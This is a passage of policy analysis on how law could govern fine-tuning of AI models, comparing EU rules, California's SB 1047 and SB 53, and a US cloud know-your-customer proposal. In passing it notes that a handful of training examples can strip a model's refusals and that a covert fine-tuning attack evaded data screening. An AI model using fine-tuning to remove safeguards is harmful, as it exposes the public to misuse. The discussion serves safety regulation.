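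Other industries already have rules for changes that one company makes to another's product. The maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, which in the United States includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that modifies a model could have to show that it meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer must notify the regulator of minor changes to an approved drug and get approval before making major ones.

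Aviation also treats small and large changes differently. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the part and its effect on the whole aircraft. A very extensive redesign may need a new type certificate. The lesson for AI is to test the tuned model as a whole and save the heaviest scrutiny for major changes.

These comparisons have limits. Aircraft modifications are expensive and fairly rare, while a tuning service may run thousands of jobs. A regulator can also identify a major change to an aircraft from its design, but as few as ten training examples can remove a model's refusals, so a system that sorted tuning jobs by size would put some of the most dangerous ones in the lightest category.

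The article's examples from chemicals and food fit disclosure better. EU suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must report suspicious transactions and check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. American makers of food additives must give directions for safe use to the companies that buy them. Neither duty depends on the supplier controlling what happens after the sale. A developer could likewise warn hosts and customers that tuning weakens a model's refusals, even after releasing the weights.

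### What Williams and colleagues recommend

They recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers as a first step. When governments regulate developers, the rules should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should then monitor harm from modified models, and regulate some modifiers if the guidance and the developers' duties are not enough.

Under their suggested test, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and one of two further conditions applied:

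- The modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly.
- The modifier had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. These might include a warning from the developer, a large gain in capability on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute.

The modifier would have to register, describe the changes and their purpose, and show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

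This test would cover someone who deliberately used ten examples to remove a regulated model's refusals. It would usually not cover a firm that weakened them by accident until the firm found out, which gives a cautious firm a reason not to test its model. Requiring the vendor or host to tell customers about failed safety tests would remove much of that incentive, because the firm would be told of failures even if it ran no tests itself.

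The EU's rules match the article's suggestions for developers much more closely than its suggestions for modifiers, though this doesn't show that the drafters relied on it:

| Suggestion in the article | Do the guidelines or the Code include it? |
|---|---|
| Developers test the effects of modification | Yes, the Code requires tests of safeguards against fine-tuning attacks |
| Developers leave a safety margin | Yes, in the Code, though not specifically for tuning |
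| Developers vet customers and monitor use | Only as examples of possible mitigations in the Code |
| Developers block very large modifications | No |
| Developers share information with modifiers | Partly, since the Code lets businesses that build on a model ask for more information |
| Modifiers add to existing documentation | Yes, for those who become providers under the guidelines |
| Modifiers register | No, though a modifier that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission |
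| Modifiers who knowingly remove safeguards have duties | No |

The Commission instead chose the one-third compute rule, although Williams and colleagues had warned that compute thresholds miss small tuning runs. They included compute only as one possible sign of danger and suggested starting at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation, which would be 10^24 FLOP using the EU's systemic-risk threshold. For the earlier vendor's model of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's threshold is about 13 times higher.

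### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 would have had a wider reach. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, it would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would also have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

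Lawmakers tried several versions of the tuning rule. An early draft apparently set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute, according to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in June 2024 set it at 3 × 10^25 operations but did not yet include the $10 million minimum.

Even the final rule would not have covered ordinary customers. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a tuning job of 10^19 operations costs about $10, which is one-millionth of the rule's $10 million minimum.

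The bill would have affected the original developers more, by requiring them to publish a safety protocol describing "in detail" how their tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. That term included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe only their general approach.

| Company | What SB 1047 would have required about tuning | Who would have received it |
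|---|---|---|
| Developer of a covered model | A detailed account of how it tested the risks of modification | The public, with redactions, and the Attorney General in full on request |
| Developer of a covered model | A yearly report by an outside auditor on its compliance | The public, with redactions, and the Attorney General in full on request |
| Developer of a covered model | A report within 72 hours if controls on modifying the model failed critically and this increased the risk of severe harm | The Attorney General |
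| Company that tuned a covered model above both thresholds | The same as the original developer | The same |
| Operator of a large computing cluster | Records of its checks on customers who used enough compute to train a covered model | The Attorney General, on request |
| Ordinary tuning customer | Nothing | Nobody |

The incident rule would have been particularly useful because it required a failed control on modification to be reported before anyone was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report of such a failure only after a death or injury.

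The bill also had a gap. It made developers responsible for "covered model derivatives", but its definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy tuned on ten examples as neither a covered model nor a derivative, at least until someone combined it with other software. This looks like a drafting mistake, since a separate clause counted unmodified copies as derivatives. An earlier draft was clearer about cheap tuning. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Wiener SJUD Analysis*, it counted a model's hazardous capabilities even if they appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

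The bill would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, ask about their business purpose, assess whether they meant to train one, and keep records for seven years. The smallest cluster it covered could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to finish the $10 tuning job in a tenth of a second. The duty would therefore not have affected ordinary tuning services.

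In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways to make a specialised model, so his objection supports duties that depend on what the tuned model does. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold and places no duties on cluster operators.

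### The proposed federal rule for cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have applied to companies much more like tuning hosts. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the proposal, describes duties for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure where customers can run their own software. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the kind of identity check banks make.

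These providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account, recording their names, addresses and means of payment. They would also have had to tell the Department, in an annual certification, how they verified customers and detected malicious cyber activity. The certification would have disclosed little about other fine-tuning safeguards, because it had no entry for screening training files or testing tuned models. It would also have gone to the Department rather than to customers or the public.

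A separate part of the proposal would have required providers to report when a transaction with a foreign customer could result in training a large model that might help with cyberattacks. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives the example of a foreign corporation that signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines.

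The rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning. Whether a provider would have to report a small tuning job on a powerful model depended on technical conditions that the Department planned to publish later.

The rule might still have missed many fine-tuning hosts. A customer who only uploads a file and picks a model can't run its own software on the host's machines, so the service may not count as infrastructure. In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini also expected the rule to cover a fairly narrow group of companies, such as the largest cloud providers and certain data centre operators. Amazon and Microsoft would probably have had duties because of their wider cloud businesses.

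AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). The government has since regulated cloud access for a different reason. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for their advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule depends on who the customer is and does not address whether a tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

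### Developers know the model

Developers can test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals before anyone else has access to it. They usually have more money and expertise than hosts or customers, and one published result could help everyone who later tunes the model. If developers had no duty to disclose, each host would have to repeat the tests, and small hosts might not bother.

Developers of open-weight models can reasonably object to being held responsible for every tuned copy, because they cannot control tuning after release. But this is not a good reason to exempt them from publishing their own tests. If a developer found that a short training run on harmless data weakened the model's refusals, hosts and customers would benefit from knowing, whoever controlled the weights.

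A second objection is that nobody can predict every modification. Developers don't need to, because they can at least test for the loss of refusals, a well-known effect. It is much harder to foresee how a specialist's data might improve a model's dangerous capabilities, so developers should be required to disclose only what they tested and what they found.

Williams and colleagues also warn that developers might respond to strict rules by banning modification or by storing customers' conversations for long periods to prove compliance. A duty only to disclose gives them less reason to do either. It could still lead a vendor with poor results to close its fine-tuning service. That might be the right outcome for a dangerous model, but customers with legitimate uses would lose access.

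### Hosts see the data and the job

Williams and colleagues include hosting providers in their account of the AI value chain but leave open whether these providers need regulation. For fine-tuning, the case for regulating them is strong. A host receives the training file, runs the job and holds the finished model, so it can carry out nearly every safeguard that a closed-model vendor can. When a customer tunes an open-weight model through a service, the host is the only company that can do this.

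A customer who dislikes a host's checks can download the model and tune it elsewhere, which greatly weakens the case for relying on hosts to stop determined attackers. Rules for companies that rent out computing power could close part of this gap, but both American proposals targeted much larger training runs or only foreign customers, and neither could have covered someone who owned the hardware.

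The risk that customers will leave matters less for disclosure. A firm that wants a safe contract-drafting model has no reason to leave a host just because the host explains what it tests, and may even prefer it to one that publishes nothing.

A host can give the same set of harmful requests to the original and the tuned model, repeat the test several times, and tell the customer how the results changed. The host can do this even if it did not build the model and doesn't know how the developer trained it or why the model refuses some requests.

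A more serious problem is that customers might be too confident in a host that says only that it "screens all data". The covert attack on GPT-4 shows that a company can inspect training data and still miss a harmful file. Hosts should therefore also have to disclose the known limits of their safeguards, but they could give the details to a regulator if publishing them would help attackers.

The law would also have to define the host's role carefully. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the unclear boundary between "model" and "system" makes it hard to decide who has which obligations. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. Under those definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, and a filter on later requests is part of the system. A screen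 that checks files before training is arguably part of neither, so a duty that names the fine-tuning service itself would be safer than one that applies only to models or systems.

### Customers know the purpose

Only the customer knows exactly what it will use the tuned model for, and it can test the model in that setting. It also decides whether to release the model to others. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

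But customers are too numerous for a regulator to supervise closely. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers fine-tune them, grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, though not all of them fine-tuned models. Many customers are small, and a malicious one is unlikely to file an honest report.

The duty could be limited to customers who offer a tuned model to other people, so a firm that tunes a model only for its own lawyers would have nothing to publish. Customers covered by the duty could state that they tuned the model, name the original and say whether they tested its safety afterwards. This burden does not seem unreasonable, since California's AB 2013 already requires a comparable statement about training data from some small companies.

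Williams and colleagues' suggestion of registration makes more sense for customers who knowingly remove safeguards. It wouldn't catch those who hide what they are doing, but if regulators found them, they would have a clear violation to act on.

### The case for no new duty

Fine-tuning is commercially valuable because it lets firms adapt a model to work that its developer doesn't understand well, such as medicine or contract law. Its low cost makes it both useful and risky. New rules tend to burden small companies most, so a demanding regime could push some of them out of the market and leave customers more dependent on a few large vendors.

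There is also little evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause, and because news reports rarely address whether someone had modified the underlying model. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that many hidden cases exist.

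These are strong arguments against making every customer who fine-tunes a model register or prove that the model is safe. They are much weaker against requiring disclosure from vendors and hosts, which would be less burdensome. OpenAI and Microsoft already disclose some of this information voluntarily.

The alternatives to regulation also depend on information. A customer who wants to follow voluntary guidance needs to know what the host has already tested, and someone who sues over a harmful model has to show what the companies did or failed to do. Governments that take Williams and colleagues' advice to wait for evidence before regulating modifiers would need incident reports that record whether the model had been fine-tuned and by whom.
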